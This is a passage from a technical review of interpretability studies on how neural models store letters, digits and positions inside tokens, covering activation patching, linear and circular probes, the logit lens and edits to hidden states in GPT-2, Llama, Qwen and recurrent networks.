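Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, changed single speech sounds in a small recurrent network that reads a word sound by sound and then repeats it. For a sound at position p, the edited state is

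z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old),

where z is the network's state after reading the word, x_old and x_new are vectors for the old and new sounds, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector φ(p) adapts the change to the position. With this kind of edit, a network that has read the sounds of "ant" should repeat "ast". Unlike the additions in GPT-J, the edit subtracts the old symbol while adding the new one, and success requires the entire output to be correct, including the sounds that should stay the same.

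The edit worked best when the added vector both shrank and rotated as the position advanced. This version outperformed shrinking alone and a variant of distributed alignment search that gave each position its own subspace. This network receives every sound as a separate input, so it doesn't need to infer what a token contains. But the result suggests that a probe direction for "s" as a first letter may be the wrong direction for "s" as a third letter.

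The edits also failed more often when the new sequence would break the sound patterns of English. If spelling edits in language models behave the same way, changing "cart" to "cast" could succeed where changing "mist" to "mgst" fails. Researchers should therefore report results for the two kinds of edit separately.

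## Patching acronyms in GPT-2 and letter counts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Researchers have also patched whole components of ordinary language models, such as a hidden state or the output of an attention head. This coarser interchange intervention can't isolate a single letter, but it can show which parts of a model a spelling task depends on. One study traced how GPT-2 Small writes acronyms, which it does well. Another tried to explain why newer models fail to count the letters in a word.

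### Acronyms in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP processes each position separately.

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) investigated which of these components turn "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" into "WVZ". They built 800 prompts of this kind from nouns that the tokenizer splits into two tokens, the first of which is a space and a capital letter. For example, "Cane" becomes " C" and "ane". Only 381 of 6,775 common nouns met this condition. They also required each acronym to consist of three single-letter tokens, which excluded strings like "ABC" that have their own token. They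 combined the nouns at random, so GPT-2 is unlikely to have memorised the acronyms.

The performance measure was the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other capitals. The average difference was 2.22, which makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the most likely wrong capital.

To find the relevant components, they changed one part of the prompt at a time. For the third letter of "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the changes look like this:

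| Changed part | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|
| Current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK |
| Previous words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK |
| Letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ |

They then ran GPT-2 on the original prompt and replaced one hidden state or head output with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls, the answer depends on that component.

### Eight heads that find and copy the letter

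When the two prompts differed in the current word, replacing the hidden state at that word's capital letter in an early layer lowered the logit difference by up to 5. From layer 8 on, the replacement mattered at the end of the prompt instead, where GPT-2 predicts the next letter. Attention heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 are mainly responsible for moving the information from the capital letter to the end of the prompt. (Head 8.11 is head 11 in layer 8, counting both from zero.) García-Carrasco and colleagues call these four letter mover heads. Patching the MLPs had no relevant effect.

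The heads must also select the right word. GPT-2 relies mainly on the letters it has already written, since changing "CK" to "BJ" did more damage than changing the first two words. The earlier words are a weaker source of the same information. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 carry it from one capital to the next, and heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 carry it from there to the end of the prompt. The full circuit for the task has eight heads.

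For the first letter, GPT-2 has no earlier letters to use and must rely on word order. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals made almost no difference to the letter mover heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspected that the heads instead use the attention weight each position gives to the marker at the start of the text, which generally shrinks further into the text. When they swapped these weights as well as the position vectors, the average prediction for the first letter changed to the third word's letter. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance because the swap produced a particular wrong letter.

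They checked the circuit by replacing the output of the other 136 heads with its average over all the prompts. This average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the need for a capital letter, but removes what distinguishes one acronym from another. The eight remaining heads produced a slightly larger logit difference than the full model. For the third letter, adding head 8.11 alone to an otherwise empty circuit raised the logit difference from about −1 to about 2.

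The weights of the letter mover heads support the same explanation. García-Carrasco and colleagues took the embedding of a capital with a leading space, such as " C", passed it through the matrices that determine what a head copies, and converted the result into logits. For the four heads combined, the logits generally favoured the same capital without the space ("C"). Inputs without a leading space showed no such pattern. This test uses no prompts, so it doesn't depend on the choice of acronyms.

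### Letters that are already tokens

The acronym study convincingly explains how GPT-2 moves a letter, but each of those letters is already a separate token. The model has to learn that " C" and "C" correspond, and it could learn this as a fact about two symbols without storing the spelling of any longer token. Replacing the state at " L" with the one from " T" also doesn't test selectivity, because the token contains no other letters that should stay the same.

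The experiment used only split words to remove a source of noise. To learn about letters inside tokens, a researcher could repeat it with words like " Name", which GPT-2's tokenizer leaves whole. If the same four heads moved an "N" from that position to the output, the first letter would have to be available in the token's hidden state. The MLPs might then matter too, since some component may have to extract the letter before a head can copy it.

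It would also help to record which letter GPT-2 writes after each exchange. A causal model with a variable for the next initial predicts "T" when the current word comes from the "Tandem" prompt. García-Carrasco and colleagues report how much the preference for "L" falls, which shows that the component matters but not whether the exchange makes GPT-2 answer "T".

### Letter counts close to chance

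Counting letters is more relevant to what tokens contain, because the letters usually lie inside longer tokens. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues tested twelve models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model's answer is its most probable next token. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing scores 33%.

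The base models, trained only to predict text, scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while Llama spread its answers nearly evenly over the three counts. Most of the instruction-tuned versions, which were further trained to follow requests, alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. The models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than the smaller ones.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the failure is structural and that scale doesn't remove it. This conclusion is too broad, because their evidence covers only models of up to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o did much better on CharBench.

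The fixed answers also make the finer error patterns hard to interpret. For example, Qwen and Gemma did worse when the letter appeared at both ends of the word. Such words contain the letter at least twice, so a model that always answers "1" gets them wrong. The worse results therefore don't show whether letters at the edges of a word are harder to encode.

### Probes for the number of letters

Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the count from hidden states. For each letter and layer, the probe computes one score per possible count and chooses the count with the highest score. They compared three positions:

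| Position of the hidden state | Probe accuracy, averaged over letters |
|---|---|
| A single token (count within that token) | Above 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Above 80% in most layers |
| Last token of the prompt | Below 80% |

The second row covers all the models compared, and the other two rows cover Qwen2.5-3B. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so some of the information appears to be lost before it reaches that token. The probes could recover the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

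The chance baseline for these percentages varies by letter. For each letter, Datta and colleagues collected 1,000 words without it, 1,000 with one occurrence, and so on until too few words qualified. A common letter like e therefore has more possible counts than a rare one like q. Chance is 50% with two equally frequent counts and 20% with five. Averaging over all letters mixes easy tests with hard ones, but accuracy above 80% is well above chance in either case.

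They kept the words in the training and test sets separate, so memorising the counts for the training words would not help a probe on new words. They give this as their main reason for omitting control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn random labels. They add that spelling cannot be inferred from a token's number in the vocabulary, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

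They are right that random labels would be uninformative here, but their claim that the design makes memorisation impossible is too strong for words of several tokens. A tokenizer may end different words, such as "happiness" and "kindness", with the same token, "ness". A probe can learn from one word that this token goes with at least two s's and apply that to the other.

Keeping training and test words separate doesn't remove correlates of letter counts either. A word with three e's is usually longer than a word with none, so a probe that detects length will do better than chance on new words. Length already helped the letter-presence probes in Sato and Sasano's tests, and it probably helps more when the probe predicts a count. Datta and colleagues don't control for length, and they don't mention keeping related words such as "distribution" and "distributions" on the same side of the split.

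Familiarity also seems to matter. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct recovered character counts better from normal words than from misspelled ones, and worst from random letters, possibly because the model has learned facts about the spelling of common words as wholes. Random strings also tend to have more tokens, whose letters the model must combine before the last position.

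### The logit lens

If the count is available at the word, the model must fail to use it somewhere on the way to the output. To find out where, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into a prediction as if it came from the last layer. For the state h at layer l, the predicted probabilities are

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l))).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output, W_U is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Comparing p(l) across layers shows at which layer an answer becomes the most probable. Results from early layers need careful interpretation because the model didn't learn W_U for those layers' states. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that early layers often give flatter, more generic distributions than later ones.

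Datta and colleagues tracked the gap

Δp = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. The gap grew towards the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute 4 percentage points to the MLP of the second-to-last layer, 9 to the attention heads of the last layer and 8 to its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. They conclude that these late components suppress a correct count that the model has already computed.

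The gap alone can't establish this. When the model answers wrongly, its final output by definition has a higher probability than the correct count, so the gap must end above zero. In early layers both probabilities may be close to zero, because the lens doesn't yet predict a number. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, applied the lens to five Llama and Qwen models counting repeated words. A number first became the top prediction between 75% and 88% of the way through the network. If letter counting follows a similar course, the gap would have to open in the last layers even if the model had never favoured the correct count.

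The gap can also grow while the correct answer becomes more probable. Suppose the last layer raises the probability of "1" from 0.10 to 0.50 and that of the correct "2" from 0.05 to 0.20. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30, although "2" is now four times as probable as before. Something like this may have happened in Qwen2.5-3B. Datta and colleagues report that the last layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points, but the contributions of that layer's components to the gap add up to 17. If the two figures are comparable, the correct answer gained about 13 points.

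The evidence of suppression would be clearer if the correct count led at one layer and fell behind at a later one. Datta and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

### Measuring restoration

Their patching experiments run in the opposite direction from those on acronyms. They copy a component from the clean prompt into the run on a corrupted prompt and measure how far this restores the preference for the clean prompt's answer. The corrupted prompt has a different word, a different letter or both:

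| Corruption | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The number of a's in apple is | The number of a's in ada is |
| Letter | The number of a's in apple is | The number of p's in apple is |
| Both | The number of a's in apple is | The number of p's in ada is |

Their measure of preference, Δ, is the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of the two most probable wrong answers. The restoration score has the same form as the normalised logit difference for "cart" and "mist":

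restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted).

With invented values of 2.0 for the clean run, 0.5 for the corrupted run and 0.8 after patching, the score is

(0.8 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2.

So the component restores a fifth of the difference between the two runs. If Δ had instead fallen to 0.2, the score would be −0.2, and the clean component would have made the correct answer less likely.

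They used a pair only if Δ clean was above zero and exceeded Δ corrupted by more than 0.5. The second condition keeps the denominator from becoming so small that a trivial change looks like a large effect. The first is meant to ensure that the model favours the correct answer on the clean prompt, but it doesn't always, because Δ uses the average logit of the wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is "2" and the logits for "1", "2" and "3" are 6.0, 5.5 and 4.0. The wrong answers average 5.0, so Δ is 0.5 and the pair can qualify, although the model answers "1".

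### Scattered effects and a negative head

Patching showed information moving from the word and the letter to later positions, starting in the middle layers. No attention layer stood out, as restoration was mostly below 5% and spread across many layers. Datta and colleagues also examined individual heads with scores of 0.3 or more and found no interpretable attention pattern, so nothing in these models resembled the letter mover heads of GPT-2.

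Such results don't rule out specialised heads. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying a clean component into a corrupted run shows whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted component into a clean run shows whether the answer depends on it. If an answer needs both components A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the answer because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it.

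Counting may well have this structure. When both the word and the letter differ, a head that supplies only the letter can't restore the count by itself. In a word of several tokens, different heads might also each supply part of the spelling. Running the patches in the other direction, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did, would be a useful check, but it could miss redundant heads, since corrupting one of two may have little effect.

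In Qwen2.5-3B, one head had a negative restoration score of about 10 to 15%. Datta and colleagues label it L32 H4, place it in the final layer, and take its score as support for suppression there. However, Venkatesh reports that the instruction-tuned version of this model has 36 layers. If the base model has the same number, layer 32 is a few layers before the end, and this head can't be one of the final-layer heads that the logit lens had pointed to.

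The size of the effect also depends on an unusual average. To keep many tiny scores from hiding a few large ones, Datta and colleagues weight each score s by its own absolute value:

average = Σ |s| × s / Σ |s|.

If nine scores are zero and the tenth is −0.15, the ordinary average is −0.015, but the weighted average is −0.15. The weighted average can therefore make a head that matters in one case out of ten look as if it had the same effect in all ten.

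Even a reliably negative head would not explain why the models miscount. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such heads appear in several tasks, including ones the model performs well. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 has some for acronyms, perhaps to keep the model from becoming overconfident. To connect the head in Qwen with the errors, a researcher would have to show that it has a stronger effect when the model is wrong.

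### Testing whether the model encodes letters and suppresses the count

Patching gives limited support to either part of the claim that these models encode the count but suppress it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces whatever differs between the prompts, and "apple" and "ada" differ in tokens, meaning and length as well as letters. A high score at the word's position therefore shows that the model uses something about the word, which could simply be its identity. Changing the queried letter from a to p avoids this problem because the word stays the same, but patching then traces the question rather than the spelling of "apple".

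A better pair is "apple" and "ample", which have the same length and differ only in their second letter, changing the number of p's from two to one. "Apple" and "table" could serve as a control. Each has five letters and one a, so copying states between them changes the word but should not change the model's count of a's. Each pair works only if the tokenizer splits its two words in the same way.

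A probe could also recover a letter count from a network that doesn't store individual letters. In a causal model with letter variables, the count for p is the number of variables L1, L2 and so on whose value is p. If a network works like this, changing only the second letter of "apple" from p to m should lower its count of p's from 2 to 1 and leave its count of l's at 1. But a network could instead store "two p's" as a fact about the token, just as it stores that an apple is a fruit. The probes would succeed in both cases, and the study doesn't distinguish between them because none of its interventions changes just one letter.

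The patching results are also hard to interpret because the models rarely count correctly. A model that always answers "1" is right whenever the count is one, so patching on such prompts may reveal what makes "1" more or less likely, which need not involve letters. The rule for selecting pairs partly addresses this by requiring the model's preference to change with the prompt. But the selected prompts may differ from those on which the models fail, which were the ones used in the logit-lens analysis.

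A patch can also get a high restoration score by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that disruption tends to weaken the leading wrong answer, which raises the logit difference Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.5 in the clean run and −1.5 in the corrupted run. A patch that makes all the answers equally likely gives a Δ of 0 and a restoration score of 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75, although the model has lost all information about the count. Reporting the logits of the individual answers would reveal this.

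### Removing the late components

The most direct test of suppression is to remove the components that supposedly cause it. If the model computes the right count and a late MLP overrides it, removing that MLP should restore the right count. Datta and colleagues didn't try this, but Venkatesh did for a related task, where the model must say how often "apple" occurs in a list that repeats the word.

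Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" for lists of ten words, although a linear probe recovered the list's length almost perfectly from every layer after the embedding. The logit lens showed "8" becoming the leading prediction at the MLP of layer 14. When Venkatesh set this MLP's output to zero, the answer stayed at "8" for lists of 9 to 11 words and became "16" for lists of 12 and 15. Zeroing the MLP never produced the right answer, and for a list of eight, which the intact model had counted correctly, it changed the answer from "8" to "7".

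In Llama-3.2-3B, the equivalent MLP is in layer 26. Replacing its output with an average from other prompts moved the logits towards the correct answer at every length tested. For lists of 8 to 12 words, the model then answered correctly in three of five cases and was one too high in the other two. This fits suppression much better. But the averages came from lists of different words, and this model answers "11" for ten such words, so the replacement itself may have pushed the output towards 11.

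In the smaller model, the lens also shows little sign of a correct count that later layers overwrite. Just before layer 14, the lens's top-ranked number was "12" for every list length from 7 to 15. The probe could recover the length from the same network, so the information was present in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes that the count is present but the output layer doesn't use it, an explanation that doesn't require suppression. In Qwen3-8B and several other models, the directions from which a probe recovers a count are almost at right angles to the rows of the output matrix that produce the digits. Their cosine similarity is at most 0.032, about what random directions would give.

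Garcia tested this by retraining only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy at counting characters rose from 49.3% to 98.0% when only those nine digits were allowed as answers. With the whole vocabulary allowed, accuracy was 57.7% under a somewhat different training objective.

Retraining nine output rows is equivalent to training a nine-class linear probe on the last hidden state. The 98.0% result therefore shows that the count reaches the position where the model answers, and that a trained classifier can extract it there. It doesn't show that the original rows cause the errors, because an earlier component might have left the count in a form those rows can't use.

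The two explanations make different predictions for the logit lens. The lens should find the count less often after the late layers than before them if those layers suppress it, but its accuracy should drop little if the output rows never read the count. On a task where Qwen3-8B counts the animals in a passage, Garcia found that the lens's accuracy peaked at 41.6% at layer 26 and was 38.6% at the final layer. The late layers therefore reduce accuracy by at most three points, far too little to explain the errors. However, the animals are separate words in the prompt, so the same comparison for letters inside a token would be more informative.

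## Changing one digit inside a number token

It is easier to change one character at a time in numbers than in words. Few one-letter changes to a word produce another token, but changing the 7 in "379" to any other digit gives another three-digit number. If a tokenizer stores every string from "000" to "999" as one token, each string has 27 neighbours that differ in one digit (nine for each digit), which makes 1,000 × 27 / 2 = 13,500 pairs. Both strings in a pair have the same length and take up one token position each. Every digit also occurs with every combination of the other two, so a probe can't predict one digit from the others, whereas in words it could predict a u after a q.

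Meta's Llama 3 comes close to this ideal. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer has a token for every number from 0 to 999, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives the same range for Llama 3.1. This range doesn't settle whether strings with leading zeros, such as "007", also have their own tokens. If they don't, each number from 100 to 999 has 26 neighbours, because its first digit can't be zero, and there are 11,700 pairs.

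Other tokenizers are less suitable. GPT-J's tokenizer has single tokens only for numbers up to 361, and according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and the early Llama models split numbers into single digits.

### Separate digits or a single value

There are two obvious causal models for the prompt "379 + 0 =". One, the digit program, stores 3, 7 and 9 in three variables and outputs them. The other, the value program, stores the number 379 in one variable and converts it into digits only when it answers.

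An exchange with "820 + 0 =" as the source distinguishes them. If a site holds the tens digit, copying it from the source should change the answer from 379 to 329. The value program has only one variable and no separate tens digit, so an exchange gives 820 if the site holds that variable and leaves 379 if it doesn't. An exchange that moved the value only part of the way might give a number between 379 and 820, such as 600, but 329 is outside that range.

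Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025) argue in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that models represent numbers by their values. According to Levy and Geva, however, the predictions of linear probes for these values correlate well with the true numbers but are seldom exactly right.

Levy and Geva first examined the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most were exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas a noisy value should mostly produce small errors. This is weak evidence about how the model stores its input, because a missed carry also makes a sum wrong by exactly 10 or 100.

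Their second task, which involves no addition, was to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differ in the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If it compared noisy values, the pairs that differ in the hundreds digit should have been the easiest, since those numbers are at least 100 apart.

### Reading a digit from a circle

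To look for the digits directly, Levy and Geva trained circular probes. A circular probe maps a hidden state h to a point on a circle, where each digit t has its own place:

P h ≈ (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

P is a matrix with two rows, fitted to minimise the squared distance between P h, where h is the hidden state, and the digit's point on the unit circle. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0. The digit 7, for example, belongs at 252 degrees, the point (−0.31, −0.95). To read a digit, the researcher divides the angle of P h by 36 degrees and rounds. Each digit position has its own probe at each layer.

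They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. A number counted as correct only if the probes predicted all its digits correctly. Accuracy, averaged over the third layer and all later layers, was 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B.

Only the Llama result is evidence about characters inside a token. Mistral's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so the model only has to copy the digits to the last position, where the probe reads them. About half of the numbers are above 999 and take up more than one token in Llama, so even the Llama figure mixes single-token and multi-token numbers.

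The same probes did far worse in other number bases. Base 9 needs no more digits than base 10 for these numbers, and its points are slightly further apart, yet accuracy was only 7% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. Base 5 was the only partial exception, at 67% for Llama and 72% for Mistral. So the probes can't simply be learning any periodic pattern they are given.

When the circle had 2,000 places, one for each whole value, accuracy fell below 1%. That comparison puts the value program at a disadvantage, because the places are 0.18 degrees apart and very little noise makes the probe miss. A digit probe can be off by up to 18 degrees and still pick the right digit. A different probe may also do better. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that number embeddings are precise, and that their precision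 explains many of a model's errors in simple arithmetic.

The digit probes also worked on numbers written as words, though less accurately. Levy and Geva tested them on "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B without retraining the probes, and accuracy peaked at 68.6% at layer 14. "Twenty-two" contains no digits, so the probes must recover something about the number in base 10 rather than just the characters of its token.

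### Turning 375 into 325

On a circle of ten digits, each digit is opposite the one five steps away. Reversing the part of the hidden state that encodes the tens digit should therefore turn a 7 into a 2 and change the answer to "375 + 0 =" from 375 to 325. Levy and Geva made this edit in Llama 3 8B for every digit of the numbers from 0 to 999. They edited the hidden state at layer 3, where the probes are already accurate and the model should not yet have copied information about the number to later positions.

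They reversed the sign of the component along the probe's two directions and scaled it by 19. They chose 19 because it was the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number | Close to it | Numbers that count as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | Up to 201 |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | Up to 21 |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 3 at most |

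A result is exact only if the edited digit is right and the other digits are unchanged. Substituting a random number would give an exact result 0.1% of the time, and a comparable edit along a linear value direction gave one less than 1% of the time. The success rates are low but well above both baselines.

The definition of "close" is less clear. Levy and Geva describe it as closer than an error of one in the edited digit, but for the units digit only the exact answer is that close, so the exact and close rates would have to be equal. The last column assumes that an error of exactly one also counts. Then about a fifth of all numbers can count as close for the hundreds digit, which makes the 50% for the units much more impressive than the 47% for the hundreds.

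Levy and Geva don't report how often the other two digits stayed the same. The 85 to 90% of edits that missed the exact target may have produced the wrong digit, changed the other digits or done nothing. This matters because the ability to change one digit without affecting the others is the main reason to think the model encodes digits separately rather than encoding the number as a single value.

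The factor of 19 is also a concern because it probably pushes the hidden state far outside its normal range, like the largest edits in GPT-J. An exchange would avoid this. With different sources, it could also test all nine alternatives to the 7 instead of only the opposite digit.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a representation that combines features of both programs. They studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled the hidden state for a number a as

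h(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) contains a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted to the data, turns these nine numbers into a hidden state. The term a grows steadily while the pairs go round in circles, so they call the shape a generalized helix. The pair with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the pair with period 10 depends only on the last digit, and the pair with period 100 depends on the last two.

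To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a problem with a different first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with the fitted state for a. They then measured how much the logit of the correct sum a + b rose:

| Inserted state, best layer | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| Actual hidden state for a | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine terms | 7.21 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
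| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J relies on periodic structure when it adds. It doesn't show whether the model uses digits or values, because the experiment replaces the whole number, which should work under either program. The result may also not extend to longer numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, because its hidden states jump at 100 along their main direction of variation.

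If a model did use a helix for three-digit numbers, it would encode the units digit separately but not the tens digit. The period-100 circle would encode the number's position within its hundred, and Levy and Geva's tens probe can't distinguish that position from a separate tens digit. On that circle, the numbers from 70 to 79 cover an arc of 32.4 degrees. If a probe centres each such arc on the correct digit, its error is at most 16.2 degrees, and any error under 18 degrees still rounds to the correct digit.

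A swap could distinguish the two accounts, given the right pair of numbers. With 379 as the base and 820 as the source, copying a true tens digit gives 329. Copying the period-100 circle would instead give the model a position of 20 within the hundred, while the period-10 circle still indicates a last digit of 9. The number that fits both best is 319. With 329 as the source, both accounts predict 329, so the test needs sources that differ from the base in other digits as well as the tens digit.

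A periodic pattern alone is weak evidence of a stored digit. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), an LSTM had a stronger period-10 signal in its number embeddings than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a probe for the last digit did no better than chance.

Models may also encode a number in several ways at once. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), how similar two numbers were to a model depended both on how far apart they are and on how many characters differ. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) recovered the logarithm of a number almost perfectly from Mistral 7B on artificial data, although that model receives each digit as a separate token. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 55 to 63% of the variation in distances between hidden states to magnitude, and only 8 to 15% to the number of digits.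 That comparison doesn't count against the digit program, because two numbers with the same number of digits, such as 379 and 820, can have no digits in common.

### Digits of a computed answer

Swapping single digits has worked better in the answers to sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity depends on one digit position. Copying the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, the answer changed to the predicted number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

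They also tracked the probability of all eight combinations of base and source digits, a check on the other digits that Levy and Geva's edit lacks. When they exchanged the units digit, the intended combination gained 31 percentage points, and the one that also took the source's tens digit gained 11. The exchange is thus fairly selective, but it also does some damage, since about 30 of the 79 points that the original answer lost went to numbers outside the eight combinations.

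These problems had no carries. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), swapping the carry itself worked for at most 12.5% of new problems. The method also depends on the tokenizer. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, and Baeumel and colleagues found no units neurons in it just before it wrote the hundreds digit.

The way a model encodes a digit can depend on the digits around it. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) tried to change one digit of Llama 3 8B's answer, such as 423 to 453, by subtracting a direction for the old digit and adding one for the new. This worked when the directions were learned from sums with the same hundreds digit, but largely failed when the hundreds digit was different. Rotating those directions by a learned amount restored most of the effect, while random rotations did not. Yan's preprint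 covers only one model, but if the result holds more widely, swapping the tens digits of 379 and 820 along fixed directions could fail even though the model stores those digits.

The results in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) fit periodic codes and separate digits about equally well. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the hidden state that holds this sum into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, but sometimes 114. An error of exactly 100 would be unlikely if the model stored the sum as a single value. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same code at every period. A model that stored the hundreds digit separately would make the same mistake if the copying failed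 to replace that digit.

Periodic codes may also matter less in other models. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), the 11 most periodic directions accounted for 84% of the effect of exchanging a number in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

### From digits to letters

Storing digits separately is very useful for arithmetic, such as using the 7 and the 2 when adding 379 and 820. Levy and Geva suggest that it also protects against noise, because an error of 1% turns the value 120 into 121 but is too small to turn any one digit into another. The r in "cart" has no comparable role, since it contributes nothing to the word's meaning and most text can be predicted without it. Success with digits is therefore poor evidence that the same model stores the letters of its words separately.

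Letters may also be encoded with a different geometry from digits. A circle suits digits because counting goes from 9 back to 0, but spelling doesn't depend on any such cycle in the alphabet. A search that allows only two directions per position could easily miss the letters.

Digits also can't replace the most demanding test for letters, which is to change a letter without changing the word's meaning. Changing 379 to 329 should change the value, so an exchange that edits one digit should have the same effect on every later answer as one that substitutes the whole token "329".

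Levy and Geva's digit probes were accurate, but most of their edits failed to produce the intended number, so even a very accurate letter probe may poorly predict how well an edit will work. Yan's result is a reason to test whether the direction for the letter r depends on the letters before it.

The digit experiments would test spelling more directly if they asked about characters instead of sums. After changing the tens digit in the hidden state for "379" from 7 to 2, a researcher could ask for the token's second character. If the model still answers "7" but gives 329 for "379 + 0", it represents the token's spelling separately from the digits it uses for arithmetic.

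## Why an intervention can fail although the letter is stored

Suppose a researcher runs distributed alignment search on the hidden state at "cart" after the fifth layer, and the best rotation it finds changes the third letter to the source's letter for only 2% of pairs. This counts against the narrow claim that the model stores the third letter along fixed directions at that position and layer. The model could still store the "r" at another layer, in another form, or as part of a larger unit such as "art". The narrow claim could also still be true if the search was too weak to find those directions, because the score would be just as low as if the model stored no letters.

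The clearest examples of this failure come from networks that read a sequence of symbols, letters or speech sounds and then reproduce it. Such a network must hold the whole sequence, so if swapping hidden states fails, the test is at fault. Because these networks receive every item as a separate input, they show what form a stored sequence can take, but not whether a subword model encodes the letters inside a token.

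### Position as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small networks to repeat lists of up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state, which must hold the whole list by the time the last symbol is read. The networks had hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers and repeated 95 to 100% of the lists without a mistake.

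Csordás and colleagues then used a variant of distributed alignment search to find a separate subspace for each position in the list. The search determined how many directions each position needed. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and an edit designed for a different kind of code. The table shows the share of lists that came out exactly as predicted.

| Size of the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
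|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, one subspace per symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Exchange, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit for a size-based code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the network of size 64, the swaps almost never worked, although the network repeated 97% of its lists. They failed because of how the network's gates control the amount of each new symbol that enters the hidden state. In the largest network, different gates close abruptly at different times, so each position in the list gets its own part of the state. In the network of size 64, all the gates close gradually together, so each symbol enters along the same directions as the one before, only more weakly, and its position is encoded by how strongly it enters.

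Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model of this code, in which each symbol enters at 0.4 times the strength of the previous one. If the symbols are letters and each letter stands for its vector, the state for "cart" is

h = c + 0.4a + 0.16r + 0.064t.

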